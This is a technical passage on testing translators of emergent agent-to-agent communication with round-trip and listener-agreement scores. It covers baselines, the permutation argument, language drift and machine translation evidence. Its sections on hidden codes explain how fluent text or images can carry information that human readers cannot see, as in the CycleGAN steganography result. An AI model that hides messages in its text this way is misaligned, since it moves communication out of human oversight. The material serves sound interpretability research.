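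For D = 0.02, the bound is √0.04 = 0.2. If a listener would expect a reward of 0.9 from the original messages, it can expect at least 0.7 from the translated ones. This is a fairly weak guarantee for such a small divergence. D must be at most 0.00125 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.05, and once D reaches 0.5, the bound no longer rules out losing the entire reward.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with sky blue and navy patches, translating the agent's message as "light" gave a divergence of 0.007, for which the bound is about 0.12. But the listener would pick sky blue after either "light" or the original message, so it would lose nothing.

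The theorem covers a single translation, but the same reasoning applies to an original message and its returned version if D measures the divergence between them. The proof has a gap because it treats two different averages as the same. D gives most weight to contexts in which both messages are likely, while the reward is averaged over all contexts. A translation that misleads listeners in contexts where it is rarely used could therefore lower the reward by more than the bound suggests. The researchers offer the result as intuition about idealised games.

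The bound works in one direction only. Similar beliefs guarantee similar rewards, but similar rewards don't guarantee similar beliefs, as the hexagon shows.

### When the listener would have done the same anyway

Listener agreement is useful evidence only if the message was affecting the listener. Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages were informative but almost entirely ignored. In each round of a game, two agents saw a new table of payoffs, exchanged messages, and then each chose an action. The table determined their rewards. Each agent's messages predicted what it would do next, which looks a lot like communication.

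The researchers then held each game fixed, tried every possible message, and measured how much the other agent's action depended on the message. This measure, which they call the causal influence of communication, was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games with two actions per player, 98% with four and 99.9% with eight. Even when the researchers replaced all the messages with random ones during training, the messages that agents sent predicted their own actions equally well. Each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message, so information about the action leaked into the message by accident. The relationship mostly disappeared when agents had separate networks for choosing actions and messages.

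In that game, a back-translator that returned arbitrary symbols would get close to 100% agreement.

The test should swap messages within a single game, as the round-trip replay does, because averages over many games can hide the listener's response. Lowe and colleagues describe a speaker that always announces its action truthfully and a listener that always makes the best reply. If the payoffs change at random, the listener takes each action equally often after any given announcement, so the average shows no influence even though the listener responds to every message.

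Referential games are safer in this respect because the listener usually can't find the target without the message. Lowe and colleagues accept success in these games as adequate evidence of communication.

Even a listener that depends on its messages may not need every symbol. Vital and colleagues trained some agents over a noisy channel that hid each symbol with a fixed probability, and others over a perfect channel. When nothing was hidden, both kinds found the right photo among 1,024 candidates 99% of the time. When each symbol had a 50% chance of being hidden, agents trained with that amount of noise still chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 11% for agents trained without noise. The agents trained with noise had learned to repeat information within a message.

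A translator that garbled half of the symbols might therefore look decent with one pair of agents and terrible with another. The comparison is only rough, because Vital's listeners could see which symbols were missing. A bad translator replaces the right symbols with wrong ones, which is probably harder for a listener to handle.

Redundancy can also come from the listener's own knowledge. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) studies language models that pass each other a key-value cache. In one task, the sender saw four made-up pairings of nonsense words and the receiver had to answer a question about them. One model answered all 1,500 trials correctly with the right cache, but scored 23 to 25%, about chance for four options, with a cache about irrelevant pairings.

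The same researchers then used standard questions that the listener could attempt without a message. On medical questions, a cache from a different question lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero. A translator could have replaced every message with an unrelated one and still appeared to preserve performance in a round-trip test. The tester needs tasks like the nonsense pairings, which the listener can't do without the message.

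It also isn't enough for the listener to need the message. Cheng and colleagues gave the nonsense-word type of test to another system, C2C, and detected no transfer of information specific to the question.

### Which baseline to use

These results are why the last step of the procedure is to test the listener on messages that can't be right, such as no message, a random message, or a real message from another game. If the listener behaves the same way on these, its agreement on returned messages proves little.

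Withholding the message and substituting the wrong one can produce quite different results. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one language model sent hidden states to another, which carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The larger of the two Qwen receivers scored about the same with no message as with a message from another task. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, where each of two agents held one of the facts needed to answer a science question, the wrong message was far worse than no message.

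| Experiment (language models) | No message, or a blank one | Another example's message | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, household tasks | 62.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |
| *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, science questions | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues, nonsense pairings | 1.8% | 11.1% | 100% |

Suppose a round trip on the science questions left the receiver with 76.7% accuracy. The returned messages would have kept half of the benefit (4.1 of 8.2 points) measured from the no-message baseline, but 88% (29.9 of 34 points) measured from the other-example baseline. A tester should report both figures, because the first describes how much of the messages' usefulness survived and the second describes how much better the returned messages were than messages about something else.

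Lowe and colleagues warn that setting a message to zero can make an agent fail even if its messages never contained anything useful, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs. This may well have happened with Cheng's medical questions, where a blank cache lowered the score by 14.7 points but another question's cache barely changed it. To measure the value of having a channel at all, Lowe and colleagues recommend training new agents without one.

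Random messages have a similar problem, because the tester's choice of noise can change the result greatly. Du and colleagues also tried a much smaller receiver, which scored 61% with the right message and 50% with no message. White noise lowered its score only to 57%, but noise with a zero average and the same pattern of variation as real messages lowered it to 14%.

A message from another game avoids most of this because it is a real message that the listener can handle. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the caches within a batch so that none went to its own question. The receiver got the same caches as before, paired with different questions. In an invented protocol, where agents reuse the same strings for many photos, the tester should also check that the substitute comes from a game with a different target and differs from the original string. Otherwise the substitute might be right by accident.

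Sometimes the baselines reveal effects that cancel out. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* compared each message with no message and with messages of similar length from four other questions. On school maths problems, messages lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 1 point overall. A message from another question lowered it by 6.17 points, and the right content restored 5.17 of them. A tester who looked only at the overall effect would conclude that the messages did nothing and that a translator had nothing to preserve.

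On harder maths problems, the same model gained 15 points from messages, but 8.33 of those points came from just receiving a message, even one about another question. A translator that returned the wrong message every time would therefore keep more than half of the gain. These figures come from small samples (100 school problems and 60 harder ones), and the estimates for a larger model on the school problems went the opposite way, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

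Listener agreement needs a baseline as well. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, receivers given a message from another question answered as they did with no message in 70 to 96% of cases. If a wrong message produces 96% agreement, a translator that scores 97% has closed only a quarter of the gap to 100%.

### Finding which translator failed

Suppose the message for the red circle comes back as the message for the red square. F may have written "red square", which G translated correctly, or F may have written "red circle", which G mistranslated. The score is the same either way. The tester can't tell which translator made the mistake by reading the English, because they don't know for certain what the original message meant.

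The same is true of averages. If each translator gets 80% of its inputs right and their mistakes are independent, about 64% of messages will survive both. A perfect F followed by a G that is right 64% of the time gives the same result, and so does the reverse. *M-GATE* lists this mixing of forward and backward quality as a limitation of its round-trip scores for human languages.

To separate the effects of F and G, the tester has to try each direction alone. For F, a person, or a model of a person, reads the English and picks from the same candidates that the listener saw. For G, people write descriptions of targets, G translates them, and the listener acts on the translations. *Translating Neuralese* includes tests of both kinds. These tests don't fully explain a failed round trip, because G may do well on people's descriptions but badly on the stranger English that F produces.

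*Speaking Your Language* tested the return direction by sending the listener messages built from a dictionary, and its results show how informative such a test can be. The simple messages that worked so well stood for positions in a sequence of numbers, such as "first" or "last", and made up only about 1% of the agents' messages. Accuracy averaged 36% for whole messages that stood for a particular number in a particular place, and 30% for messages assembled from a part for the number and a part for its position. When the researchers blanked out the position part, accuracy fell to 22%, close to chance, so the dictionary was probably at least partly right about that part.

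The low scores may still be due to wrong dictionary entries. But the researchers suspect that some symbols depend on context, much as English speakers "pilot" a plane but not a car, or that the agents combine symbols in ways a simple dictionary can't represent.

The listener may be at fault too. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about teams of language-model agents, where a failure can come from an uninformative message or from a useful one that the receiver fails to use. Its experiments include runs that replay a fixed message and others that swap the sender. A similar approach would work for translators. If replacing F fixes the problem while G and the listener stay the same, F was probably the cause. If several back-translators fail on the same English sentence, F is again the most likely cause.

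Cheng and colleagues could rule out the receiver as the source of the errors more directly. One of their models, Mistral-Nemo-12B, answered 84 to 86% of the nonsense-word questions correctly from the relayed cache, but at least 499 out of 500 when its prompt contained the same facts as plain text. The model could use the information, so the loss came from the relay. An agent that understands only its own protocol can't take that test, because there is no plain-text version to give it. The closest substitute is to check how well the agent does with the original messages, and to judge the translators only on games it can win with them.

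## Why a perfect round trip can accompany a wrong translation

Even if the original messages work, the controls behave as they should, and every message comes back intact, the English in the middle can be false, like the sentence about elephants that was translated back into the zebra message. One can easily prove that such mistakes are always possible.

### The permutation argument

Assume that F and G return every message, so G(F(m)) = m for every m. Let π be any permutation of the texts that F produces, meaning a rule that reassigns the texts among themselves without using any of them twice. Now build a second pair of translators. The new forward translator applies F and then π, and the new back-translator undoes π and then applies G:

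F′(m) = π(F(m)) and G′(t) = G(π⁻¹(t))

The new pair also returns every message:

G′(F′(m)) = G(π⁻¹(π(F(m)))) = G(F(m)) = m

The listener receives the same message as before, so listener agreement is 100% too. But if F translated every message correctly, F′ mistranslates every message whose text π changed.

Running the trip in reverse doesn't help. If F(G(t)) = t for each of these texts, then F′(G′(t)) = π(F(G(π⁻¹(t)))) = π(π⁻¹(t)) = t.

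Perfect recovery shows that F, unlike the colour-only translator, never gives two messages the same text. If F did, G would receive identical text for both and get at least one of them wrong. But F can give each message a different text without those texts being true.

The argument also applies outside language. *AlignFlow* (2019) formalizes it for systems that translate between two kinds of data, such as two styles of image. For vectors, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that the forward translator in a linear pair can include any invertible transformation, as long as the backward translator undoes it. A continuous protocol therefore has infinitely many wrong translators that pass the round-trip test.

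### Twenty-four dictionaries for four cards

In the earlier example without the synonym e, the four cards (red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square) have messages a to d, in that order. The four English descriptions can be assigned to the four messages in 24 ways, and G can undo any of them.

| True descriptions | Number of dictionaries | Message recovery | Listener agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
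| All four | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| One | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| None | 9 | 100% | 100% |

With four messages, a dictionary can't get exactly three descriptions right, because the fourth description would have only its own message left. Someone who picked a dictionary at random would get one of the four descriptions right on average, but would still get a perfect round-trip score every time. With ten messages there are 3,628,800 possible dictionaries, of which only one is right and about 37% make every description false.

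Some of the false dictionaries look quite sensible. One of the nine translates every colour correctly but swaps "circle" and "square", so it gets every shape wrong.

Agents can misunderstand each other in a similar way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents in separate rooms invent signals. The sender saw the state of its room, the receiver chose an action without seeing that state, and both learned only whether they had earned a reward. Pairs always ended up coordinating perfectly, but sometimes the receiver took the rewarded action even though the sender would have understood the same signal to call for a different one. Such agents then failed to coordinate with a newcomer. F and G are like the original pair, with a person who reads the English as the newcomer.

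### Copying and hidden codes

A relabelled dictionary at least uses ordinary words to tell the messages apart. A pair of translators can also pass without translating at all.

The simplest way to get a perfect round trip from a wrong translation is to copy. F puts the agents' symbols straight into the text, and G reads them back out. Given s44 followed by five s53s, F would output "s44 s53 s53 s53 s53 s53" as its English translation. Levy's system could do this in principle, since one model handles both languages and its vocabulary includes the symbols. The round-trip score does not penalize copying, and some older systems for human languages did copy words this way.

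Anyone reading the text would notice a copied "s53". Copying is harder to notice when the agents' code already consists of fragments of English, because a copied abbreviation can pass for a technical term. Language-model agents often use this kind of code.

A translator can also hide a code in fluent text. The colour-only translator recovered only half of the card messages because it wrote just "red" or "blue". Suppose it now writes "It's red" for a, "It is red" for b, "It's blue" for c and "It is blue" for d. Every sentence is true, and G can recover every message from the colour and whether there is an apostrophe, but a reader still learns only the colour.

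A single paragraph can be long enough for a code like this. Each choice between two equally natural wordings can carry one bit, and a message of six symbols from an alphabet of 64 contains at most 36 bits. A paragraph with 36 such choices could therefore carry any possible message, whatever the paragraph was about. Ten choices would be enough for agents that use only 1,000 different messages. The code can also develop without anyone designing it. If training rewards F for writing text that G can decode, it will tend to reinforce any quirk of wording that helps.

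### The photograph inside the map

The classic demonstration of a hidden code comes from image translation. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN, which learns to convert one kind of picture into another without matched examples, on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another did the reverse. Training rewarded them for producing realistic pictures and for reproducing the original after a round trip.

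The returned photographs were suspiciously good. One original showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots reappeared in exactly the same places in the returned photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph the researchers tried.

The researchers zoomed in on the parts of the maps that looked solid and found slight variations between pixels. A filter that exaggerates local contrast revealed these variations as a pattern that a real map didn't have. They then added random noise to the maps. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the returned photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was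 therefore in the faint pattern rather than in the roads and blocks that a person would see.

They could also plant a pattern of their own in almost any map, using invisible changes that made the second network produce whatever aerial photograph they wanted.

Chu and colleagues attribute this to the details that maps leave out, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. Many photographs fit the same map, so a map with no hidden information isn't enough to reconstruct a particular photograph. The model was trained to reconstruct the original anyway. Agent messages could create the same problem if they contain details, such as the camera angle, that English captions usually leave out.

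The CycleGAN result is good evidence that hidden codes can arise without anyone intending them, but we can't infer much from it about how common they are in text. CycleGAN's training adjusts the first network directly to help the second, whereas the back-translation training of Lample and colleagues doesn't. English also has no equivalent of an invisible change in brightness, so a code in text has to use visible words, spelling or punctuation.

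### Attempts to remove the hidden signal

In the roof example, the map was incomplete. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a case where the intermediate picture was false. CycleGAN had to turn frames from a driving game into diagrams that label each object by colour. It labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet still reconstructed the car perfectly from that diagram.

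The researchers tried two changes to the training. One added faint noise to each translated picture before the return trip. The other added a network that compared the original and returned pictures and predicted which was fake. In a test that converted pictures of one computer-generated person into another, translation error fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and to 23.6 with the extra network. Making it harder to hide information in the translated pictures therefore improved the translations, though the second method still left some hidden information about road markings in the driving diagrams.

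Not every kind of interference works. In *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied a system that erased wrinkles and moles when it added glasses to a photograph of a face, then restored them when it removed the glasses. Blurring, flipping and rotating the edited faces during training didn't solve the problem. Giving the network a separate route for fine detail, and adding another network to check for that detail in the result, worked better because it reduced the need to hide information.

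In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into artificial microscope images. In one severe case, the image showed only one nucleus, yet the drawing reconstructed from it showed all the original nuclei almost perfectly. The researchers then filtered out the finest detail (the upper half of the image's frequencies) before converting the images back into drawings. The images still didn't fully match the original drawings, but the reconstructed drawings now matched the images, so the round trip no longer concealed the errors.

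This made the artificial images more useful. Utz and colleagues paired them with the returned drawings to train a program that finds nuclei in real microscope images. On the more varied of two datasets, the share of correct detections rose from 74% to 94%. The F1 score, which also accounts for missed nuclei, rose less, from 68.6 to 74.0. Adding noise instead of filtering gave an average F1 of 50.3, with very large differences between runs.

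### When "punk" meant "child"

Relabelling has also occurred in text. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one agent to translate photo captions from French into English and a second to translate that English into German. Both had already learned translation from transcripts of talks. In the joint training, the first agent's reward depended only on how likely the second was to produce the correct German. Like a round-trip test, this method scores the intermediate text by the final output, although it isn't a round trip because it ends in German rather than French.

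The German improved while the English deteriorated, a process known as language drift. The ranges in the table cover the four language models used to judge how natural the English was.

| Training | English, BLEU | German, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, reward for correct German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Added reward for natural English | 21.63–25.05 | 26.88–27.67 |
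| Added rewards for natural English and for matching the photo | 23.65–26.24 | 27.82–28.08 |

Much of the gain in German came from the second agent getting used to captions. Letting the first agent change as well added only about 2 points to the German score and took nearly 15 off the English one. (BLEU also penalises bad grammar and repetition, so not all of the lost points represent lost meaning.)

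One model started using "punk" for "child". It wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second agent correctly produced the German for a child sitting on a rock. Among 35 captions whose English version contained "child", the model used "punk" 15 times. Nothing in its training data connected the two words, so the agents must have acquired this usage during joint training. As in the permutation argument, one agent changed the label and the other changed it back.

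Rewarding natural English made most of the text readable again, but the researchers still saw some swapped words. They found none once they also rewarded English that matched the photo.

### Can the statistics of English identify the right dictionary?

A natural objection is that a translator trained on real captions can't use just any permutation. If it used "punk" for every child, the word would appear far too often in its English. Matching the statistics of real English should therefore rule out most false dictionaries.

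Suppose the translator has to use each description as often as people do. The table gives the frequencies of a, b, c and d, and of the English descriptions of the same cards, in the same order.

| Messages | English descriptions | Dictionaries that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 1, the right one |
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | 4, including the right one |
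| 25% each | 25% each | All 24 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 1, with every description false |

The frequencies identify the right dictionary when they are unequal and agree across the two languages, but they don't help when they are equal. The last row is more worrying because the frequencies clearly favor a dictionary that is completely wrong. This could happen with photographs if people mostly mention the animals while the agents mostly signal the background.

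*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of measure-preserving automorphisms, which rearrange data without changing its overall distribution. One example is reflecting every point of a bell curve about the average. A translator can apply such a rearrangement first and still produce output with exactly the right statistics. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, existing methods that were supposed to rotate a 7 produced a different digit. Such rearrangements exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions, so the problem affects protocols made of vectors. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) likewise notes that a translation can be reversible and have the right statistics without preserving the meaning of any particular item.

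### What theory says about translation without pairs

Relationships between words can provide clues to a translation, as frequencies can. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with Welsh. The Welsh sentence "bwytaodd siarc siarc" repeats a word, and only one of the four English sentences does the same, "sharks eat sharks", so "siarc" probably means shark. Another Welsh sentence pairs "siarc" with "eog", and the English sentences pair sharks with salmon, so "eog" probably means salmon. The frequency of whole sentences doesn't help here because each sentence appears only once.

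For the same reason, a consistent mistranslation is hard to keep plausible. If a translator of whale calls always writes "ocean basin" for "reef", it will eventually describe sea turtles in the ocean basin, where they don't live. The language model GPT-3 rated one such passage about 1,000 times less likely than the version with "reef".

The theory makes this precise under a few assumptions:

- The correct translator never gives two messages the same translation, and it belongs to a known family of K candidates.
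- The learner has a measure of how plausible each English text is, which never gives a correct translation zero probability.
- The learner can find the candidate whose translations are the most plausible overall, however much computation that takes.

It does not assume that the two languages have similar grammar or that the available texts discuss the same subjects.

In the first of two simplified models, some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The model removes each possible text from both languages with probability α. A wrong translator will eventually turn a real message into nonsense, which gives the learner a reason to reject it. Let N be the number of possible source texts before the removal and n the number of recorded messages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of messages that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most

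(6/α) × max(1/n, 16/N) × ln(6K/δ)

Suppose 10% of texts are nonsense and it takes 1,000 bits to specify a translator, so there are K = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible translators. To guarantee an error below 5% with 99% confidence, the learner needs about 840,000 recorded messages from a language with at least 13 million possible texts. In practice the learner might need fewer, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some families of translators no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

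The result depends on limiting the candidates in advance. If every permutation of N texts is a candidate, K is N! and the bound is always above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. This is a problem for the referential games described earlier, where agents mostly repeat the same strings. A large network could probably memorise almost any dictionary of those strings, so requiring the translator to be a neural network doesn't narrow the candidates much.

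The second model uses facts that connect pairs of things, like the sentences about sharks and salmon, and requires the translator to work word by word. The source language has r things, English has R, and each thing in English has d connections on average. Here α measures how far the two languages agree on the connections. The error is at most of the order of

log R / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log R / n)

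The second term shrinks as the learner records more messages, but the first doesn't. If two animals eat the same things and have the same predators, the learner can't tell them apart, however much text it has. More connections leave fewer indistinguishable items, so a richer language is easier to translate. Experiments with small artificial languages confirmed this.

Translating word by word would also help with the cards if each message had one symbol for colour and one for shape, leaving only 8 of the 24 dictionaries. But the translator could still swap "circle" and "square", and with equal frequencies the text would contain no evidence against the swap.

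In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) tested whether English output alone can reveal a bad translator. They translated each part of a text separately and asked a language model whether the parts made more sense in their original order or shuffled. They tried this on 15 translators and 100 Wikipedia articles in languages with little available text. The translators' average scores correlated at 0.96 with scores based on the English versions of the articles. For single articles the correlation was only 0.54, so the method is much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation.

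A test that depends on the order of messages would be of little use for separate rounds of a referential game, which have no natural order. It could also miss a translator that consistently swaps one thing for another, since a story about a giraffe may make just as much sense if every giraffe becomes a zebra. Goldwasser and colleagues raise a similar worry about two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

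### What the speaker's observations add

A record of what the speaker saw when it sent each message can identify the right dictionary when the text alone can't. Suppose all four cards are equally common, and the tester sees the speaker send "a" for the red circle. Only 6 of the 24 dictionaries translate "a" as "red circle". A second card with its message leaves 2 dictionaries, and a third leaves only the right one.

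Even partial information helps rule out wrong dictionaries. If the tester knows only which messages the speaker sent for red cards, 4 dictionaries remain. If the tester also knows which messages it sent for circles, only 1 remains. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) applies this idea to images. It matches several corresponding groups instead of the two collections as a whole, because a false translation is less likely to fit every group.

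Shrestha and colleagues prove that one matched pair can be enough to identify the true translation for continuous data, provided that the translation is smooth and reversible and each input feature affects its own distinctive set of output features. In practice they find that ten pairs or fewer usually give sensible results on images. A protocol made of separate symbols isn't smooth, so the guarantee doesn't cover the giraffe messages.

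Comparing the English with the photo can show that the English is false, but a true description may still be a bad translation. To find out whether "giraffe" mistranslates a message that means "dry grass", the tester needs a photo of dry grass without a giraffe. If the speaker sends the same message for that photo, "giraffe" is the wrong translation.

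## What machine translation research found about round-trip scores

A wrong translation can pass a round-trip test, but the test would still be useful if this rarely happened. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens with agent protocols. Machine translation researchers can measure it for human languages because they have reference translations and people who read both languages. They start with human text, such as an English sentence, and translate it into German (the outward translation) and then back into English (the return translation). They then check whether good scores for the returned English go with good scores for the German.

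### Somers's two experiments

People who know only one language have long judged free online translators by translating a text into another language and back. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) tested this method on five services: Babelfish, Freetranslation, Systran, ProMT and Worldlingo.

The first experiment tested whether round-trip scores could identify the best translation service. Somers used four texts of about 100 sentences each. Two were French web pages, from the tourist offices of Marseille and the ski resort of Barèges, to be translated into English. The other two came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, one to be translated from French into English and the other from English into German. Each of the five services translated every text out and back, which gave 20 pairs of BLEU scores. The outward and round-trip scores had almost no correlation (−0.04). For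 two of the texts, the service with the best outward translation ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

The second experiment tested whether round-trip scores can show which texts are hard to translate. Somers used only Freetranslation and compared three of the harder texts with three easy ones (*Goldilocks and the Three Bears*, Canadian weather forecasts and a tourist phrasebook). The easy texts got somewhat better outward scores, but all six got about the same round-trip score. The correlation between outward and round-trip scores was −0.31.

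Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless, and then translated that back into a perfect "tit for tat". A longer sentence described Russian courts that had acquitted a man and "made it clear" that people have a right to environmental information. In the German translation, the courts released him and made it "cleans", and the sentence came back in English as "the courts it released have has cleans made". This is gibberish, but it contains about two thirds of the original words, so it would score 59 on BLEU.

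A good translation can also produce a bad round trip. Babelfish translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into quite acceptable Italian, but its translation back into English began "Selections this connection in order to watch".

Round-trip scores were often higher than outward scores, and the gap was widest where the outward translation was worst. Somers attributes this to the services translating word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. Word-for-word translation is easy to reverse, so a bad translation can come back close to the original.

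Somers concluded that round trips are good for "absolutely nothing", which is a bit strong for evidence from 20 pairs of scores and six texts. Using the F-score, another measure of word overlap, the two experiments found correlations of 0.61 and 0.59. Somers called the 0.61 nowhere near useful. It is probably too weak for choosing between services with similar scores, but it isn't zero. Somers also conceded that both measures give higher scores for matching vocabulary whether or not the sentence makes sense, and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings.

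### Was copying to blame?

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the early failures to copying. Statistical systems, which were common before neural networks, built translations from phrases in their training data and often left unknown words untranslated. An English word left in a German translation usually lowers that translation's score, but it is still correct when the sentence is translated back into English. In one of the paper's examples, a system that leaves "reclassified" and "Biotech" in English gets a higher round-trip score than a better translator.

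To test the idea, the researchers trained statistical systems to translate between English and each of German, Czech and French. They ran the systems once with unknown words copied and once with them dropped, then compared outward and round-trip BLEU scores. The table gives two correlations between these scores. Pearson's r measures how closely they follow a straight line, and Kendall's τ measures only how similarly they rank the systems.

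| Direction | Pearson, copying | Pearson, no copying | Kendall, copying | Kendall, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

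Since the researchers changed only the treatment of unknown words, copying must have caused the reversal in these systems. But the Pearson figures exaggerate how clear the result is. For French to English with copying, Pearson's r is −1.00 while Kendall's τ is positive. This can happen when one or two systems score very differently from the others and almost entirely determine the slope of the line. Kendall's τ is probably more reliable here, and it averages −0.22 with copying and 0.55 without, so round trips ranked these systems moderately well once the copying stopped.

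It is less clear whether copying explains Somers's results. Babelfish copied "tat" into the Portuguese, but the German sentence about the courts contains no leftover English. Most of its original words came back because the service translated them into German and then back into English. Zhuo and colleagues mention reversible rules in general as a possible cause, but copying is the only such rule they switched off.

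Neural systems also copy words from the source text. In a 2023 paper, Zhuo and colleagues found that a neural system copied about 9% of words when translating between German and English, compared with 17 to 21% for a statistical one. Most of the neural system's copies were names that are the same in both languages, so the two systems probably differ more in harmful copying than in total copying. In their abstract, they say neural translation has no copy mechanism, which is true of a built-in rule for unknown words but not of copying in general.

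*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) presents the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the copying explanation. It examines how well round-trip BLEU scores matched human ratings of translation systems from two competitions, one in 2012 with statistical or rule-based systems and one in 2019 with neural systems. If copying were the main problem, the older systems should show the weaker correlations.

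| Direction | 2012 systems | 2019 neural systems |
|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 0.26 | −0.63 |
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| German to English | 0.53 | 0.13 |

All three correlations for the older systems are positive, and in two of the three directions the neural systems did worse. The comparison with the copying experiment isn't exact, because Moon and colleagues used Google Translate for every return translation and human ratings as the standard. Still, while copying can ruin a round-trip score, scores based on word overlap can also fail without much copying.

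### Predicting the quality of neural translations

Zhuo and colleagues got much better results than Somers when they moved to neural systems. They predicted a system's outward score with a simple formula that uses round trips from both ends:

predicted score for A→B = w₁ × (score for A→B→A) + w₂ × (score for B→A→B) + constant

The researchers chose the weights using one neural system and a set of language pairs for which they had reference translations. They then tested the formula on other pairs and on two other systems, one of them Google's. The predicted BLEU scores correlated with the real ones at 0.93 to 0.95, with an average error of 1.8 to 4.1 points. The formula worked about as well on languages they had not used to choose the weights.

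These correlations are across language pairs, which differ enormously in difficulty. Round-trip scores can therefore correlate well just by reflecting that a system is worse at a rare language than at French. When the researchers looked only at translation from moderately common languages into rare ones, the correlation for the original system fell to 0.22.

Ranking several translators of the same language is closer to what a tester of agent translators would want. For this, Zhuo and colleagues took ten language pairs from a 2020 competition and ranked five neural systems on each. The average Pearson correlation was 0.58 when the round trips started in the language that the systems were translating from. When the trips started in the language that the systems were translating into, it was 0.86, and the second kind of trip did better for eight of the ten pairs. For English to Czech, the figures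 were 0.25 and 0.94. (With five systems per pair, any single figure could easily be off by a lot.)

To test how well a system translates English into Czech, the tester can start with a real Czech sentence, translate it into English and then translate it back. The last step is the English-to-Czech translation being tested, and the tester can compare its output with the original sentence. If the tester starts with an English sentence instead, the final output is in English, so the Czech translation is never scored separately.

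By the same reasoning, the reverse trip might be better for judging a forward translator F, since F writes the final English. It would still miss consistently swapped words and any message that the test sentences don't produce.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

BLEU penalises paraphrases. Moon and colleagues give the example "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly", which came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately." The meaning is almost unchanged, yet BLEU ranked this round trip 1,947th out of 1,997. BERTScore, which can recognise paraphrases, ranked it 1,033rd.

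They then checked how well each measure matched human ratings of neural systems from the 2019 competition. For comparison, the last row of the table gives an ordinary score based on a reference translation, with no round trip.

| Measure | Whole systems, into English | Whole systems, out of English | Single sentences, into English | Single sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
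| Round trip, BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Reference translation, chrF | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The figures for whole systems are Pearson correlations, and those for single sentences are a version of Kendall's τ, so the two halves of the table aren't on the same scale. For single sentences, a τ of 0.12 means that round-trip scores matched people's preference between two translations 56% of the time, and 0.27 means 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

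Whole systems are easier to judge because accidents on individual sentences average out over a long test. Even then, the results varied widely. The correlation for BERTScore was 0.97 for English to Kazakh but 0.07 for English to Chinese. The correlation tended to be high when the competing systems differed widely in quality. When Moon and colleagues compared only the best few systems, the round-trip correlations generally fell towards zero or below, although the meaning-based scores held up better than word overlap.

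Zhuo and colleagues also found single sentences difficult to evaluate. Their combined round-trip measures correlated with human ratings at 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. A model trained to estimate translation quality reached 0.47 and 0.64 without any round trip, and adding the round-trip scores raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67.

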